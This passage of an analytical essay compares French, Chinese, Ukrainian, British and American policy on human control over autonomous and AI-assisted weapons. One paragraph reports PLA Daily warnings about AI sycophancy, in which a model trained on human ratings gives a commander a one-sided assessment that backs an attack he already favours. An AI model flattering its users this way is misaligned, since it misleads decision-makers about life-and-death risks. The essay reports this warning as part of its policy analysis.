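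The ministry promised to study the opinion and condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, according to ActuIA's *Intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux*. But the opinion also encouraged research into them, so that France could defend itself and keep up. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of arms procurement, told Franceinfo that France did not want a machine to choose its own mission, but that the committee had not forbidden work on autonomous systems. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute IFRI, called this a sleight of hand. She argued that France could develop everything a fully autonomous weapon needs while promising to keep a human in the loop, until war became too fast for the human to think.

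### Does the French line still hold?

The distinction between autonomous weapons and SALIA seems to hold formally. In July 2026 a resolution before the National Assembly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but exempted SALIA, citing the 2021 opinion. Lecoq (2026) proposed deleting the exemption in *Amendement N°AE9* because he thought the distinction might cause confusion. The amendment is recorded as not defended, so members did not have to decide whether he was right.

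Within that limit, the committee has become more willing to let commanders choose how much to automate. In a second opinion, Vie publique's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, it ties the human decision to the context and recommends systems whose level of automation commanders can vary. It says some tasks will have to be automatic under a massed attack, but humans must still decide whether to accept or refuse a risk.

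The second opinion also covers decision-support systems, which the committee had deliberately left out in 2021. It says that an operator's doubts about a machine's result are legitimate and that he must be free to decide differently. This is a useful protection against automation bias because an officer who overrides the software can cite an official text in his support, though it won't help much if he has only 20 seconds to decide and nothing else to check the result against.

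On 12 November 2026, Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy head of the ministry's defence AI agency, presented a policy of "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control, according to Entrevue's *Comment la France veut réguler l’intelligence artificielle militaire sans freiner ses armées*. The magazine describes this as a change from a rule requiring an operator to take part in every decision to attack. The 2021 opinion was already looser than that rule because it let commanders assign attacks to a machine in advance. The new wording is closer to the American standard and just as flexible.

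The army will soon have to apply it. General Jacques de Montgros, who became its head in the summer, told AFP in late November that on AI and autonomous systems "we all have many more questions than answers". Boursorama's *On tatonne* (2026), which carried the interview, reports that a robotic combat unit called Pendragon should enter service in the summer of 2027 with about a dozen robots and 70 drones, able to carry out missions fully autonomously. Whether the robots and drones count as SALIA will depend on who sets the limits of each mission and whether the software can change those limits.

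### China: cautions in the army's newspaper

On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published an article arguing that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment". According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article said that human commanders can respond to a changing situation and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within set limits and often lacks originality. It also said that human control keeps someone accountable.

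In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. He found 45 articles with such phrases in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

Much of that increase reflects the paper's growing interest in AI. Articles that mention AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share that stress the commander's final authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim searched for keywords, so his counts can't measure how seriously each article argues the point.

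Some warnings are technical. The South China Morning Post reported that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A commander who already favours an attack might therefore get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. Other articles warn that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. American officers have said less in public about sycophancy, although it could affect Maven's users as easily as Chinese officers.

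*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Nothing appears in it without authorisation, so it would be a mistake to read these articles as officers defying their leaders. Editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions, according to *PLA Daily translation*, an English version of a January 2025 article on advanced AI and war. If the leadership approved a warning, the paper could print it whether every Chinese general privately agreed or nearly all of them disagreed. The article is therefore evidence of what the institution allows officers to discuss, but almost no evidence of how many of them believe it.

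Permitted debate can still include real disagreement. The January 2025 article appeared in a regular column on AI-enabled warfare, which had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. CNA, an American research organisation, found in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* that most Chinese military writers expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but a minority disagreed. Even the majority expected humans to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. On this view, a commander can keep final authority over a battle without approving each attack.

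The paper often discusses bad training data, and it also discusses false reporting by military units. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article suggesting that officers who fear a purge might send false reports that corrupt the data military AI depends on. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior generals, which left only two members on a commission that normally has seven.

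An officer could hardly publish that argument, because it would blame Xi Jinping's own campaign for the problem. Lim adds that officers may be silent because they cannot write about the danger or because they have not seen it. He also suggests that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he does not trust, which is plausible, but Lim is inferring Xi's motives.

China's official policy allows for many kinds of autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the arms talks in Geneva, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn to exceed what humans expected. This description is close to a SALA and would not cover most weapons that select their own targets. Xi's government and Washington have jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Procurement records that Lim cites from other researchers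 show that China's armed forces are developing AI for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what designers of Chinese weapons must do to preserve human authority.

### Ukraine: limits under fire

In January 2023, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka, told the Associated Press that Ukraine's military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. "We have not crossed this line yet", he said, but he didn't know what would happen in the future. If his account is right, Ukraine began with a stricter rule than France's or America's. In the same report, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, called such weapons a logical and inevitable next step.

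Jamming has since led both armies to automate the last part of a drone attack. This does not necessarily cross Honchar's line. As defence minister in 2026, Fedorov described an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of shooting down a Shahed, the attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the operator watches the targets move, picks one and orders the strike, and the interceptor does the rest. The remaining 5 per cent includes choosing the target, which makes the interceptor semi-autonomous under US policy. The Shahed it attacks is also uncrewed.

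Fedorov wanted to go further. He said autonomous weapons were the new nuclear weapons and would protect the countries that had them (Večernji list's *'Ministar dronova' mijenja pravila ratovanja*). President Volodymyr Zelensky had also compared them to nuclear weapons, but to argue for regulation. He told the United Nations in September 2025 that global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear arms. A country in an arms race can consistently want both autonomous weapons and global rules on their use.

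The Ukrainian officers' objections reported in the press were mostly practical. Critics inside the army called Fedorov's plans for robotic war fanciful, according to MTV Uutiset's Finnish report *Myllerrys Ukrainan johdossa kiihtyy*. They pointed out that drones work badly in fog and wind and that soldiers in trenches still need weapons. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, wanted artillery shells, while Fedorov had reportedly criticised buying them. Zelensky sided with Syrskyi and, on 17 July 2026, dismissed Fedorov, who had been in his post for six months.

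The opposite happened in Washington, where generals lost their posts and civilian leaders kept theirs. The Ukrainian dispute was partly about money, and analysts also thought Zelensky was removing a potential rival, so its outcome doesn't show that Ukraine chose caution about autonomous weapons.

In an interview after his dismissal, Fedorov said that sensors, drones and "machine guns mounted on automated turrets" could replace most front-line infantry (Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*). He did not say in the reported remarks who would approve each shot. If a soldier does so remotely, the turret helps keep that soldier alive. But a turret that fires at anyone it detects is choosing human targets by itself, which is much harder to accept than shooting down a Shahed drone.

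Wartime secrecy makes it hard to establish what limits either side now observes. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a computer module in the wreckage with readable object-recognition software. Such code can show what a drone could recognise, but to establish that the drone chose its target, investigators would also need to rule out that an operator had marked the target first. AFP reported the same month, in *Des machines "imprévisibles" qui décident de tuer* (Boursorama), that experts knew of no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

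A reported Ukrainian plan to shut down Moscow's airports is equally uncertain. Two anonymous sources told *The Atlantic* of preparations to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night that could identify targets despite jamming, but a presidential official denied that the project existed (Thomas, 2026, in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*). Necessity is a stronger argument for autonomy on a front line with few civilians than around a city of about 13 million people.

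### What each channel lets through

The four countries disagree about what they are warning about. Their positions are far apart on, for example, the drones that hunt artillery inside a five-kilometre square with no radio link and no operator choosing which guns to attack.

| Country | How its stated policy would treat those drones |
|---|---|
| Britain | No official definition; ministers would have to judge whether human involvement suited the context |
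| France | Allowed as SALIA, if a commander sets the limits and the software cannot change them |
| China | Outside the class of weapons described in its 2018 paper |
| Ukraine | Prohibited in January 2023, by Honchar's account; no current rule is public |
| United States | Autonomous, so subject to senior review unless the deputy secretary waives it |

Official promises to keep humans in control, and the warnings behind them, are therefore hard to compare. For example, a French officer can support his country's ban on "autonomous" weapons and still want drones that General Selva might have refused.

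The channel also affects which warnings outsiders hear. France's committee gives officers time to work out conditions in detail, and because it is permanent, it could return to decision-support systems after leaving them out. But the minister chooses its members and asked for both opinions. The committee also publishes one agreed text, so a general could argue for stricter rules and lose without outsiders knowing.

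Britain's inquiry could choose its own witnesses and tell ministers that they had not kept their word. It was better at exposing weak policy than at revealing what serving officers thought. It closed once it had reported, so its members could not keep asking whether the government had acted on the answers it gave.

*PLA Daily* carries far more articles on the subject than either of those bodies could produce, and some are technically sophisticated. The number of articles is weak evidence of how strongly soldiers feel, and the paper is least useful as a source on warnings that would embarrass the leadership. In Ukraine, soldiers quickly notice failures such as a drone that cannot fly in fog, because they need the drone at the time. Mistakes in choosing targets are easier to miss, particularly behind enemy lines, and a commander short of infantry has little reason to look for them.

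None of these channels lets people who have used a system criticise it without their superiors' approval, as anonymous interviews did for the Israeli officers who described Lavender. Anonymous accounts are hard to verify, but in all four countries an officer who has watched a targeting system fail would have difficulty telling the public about it any other way.
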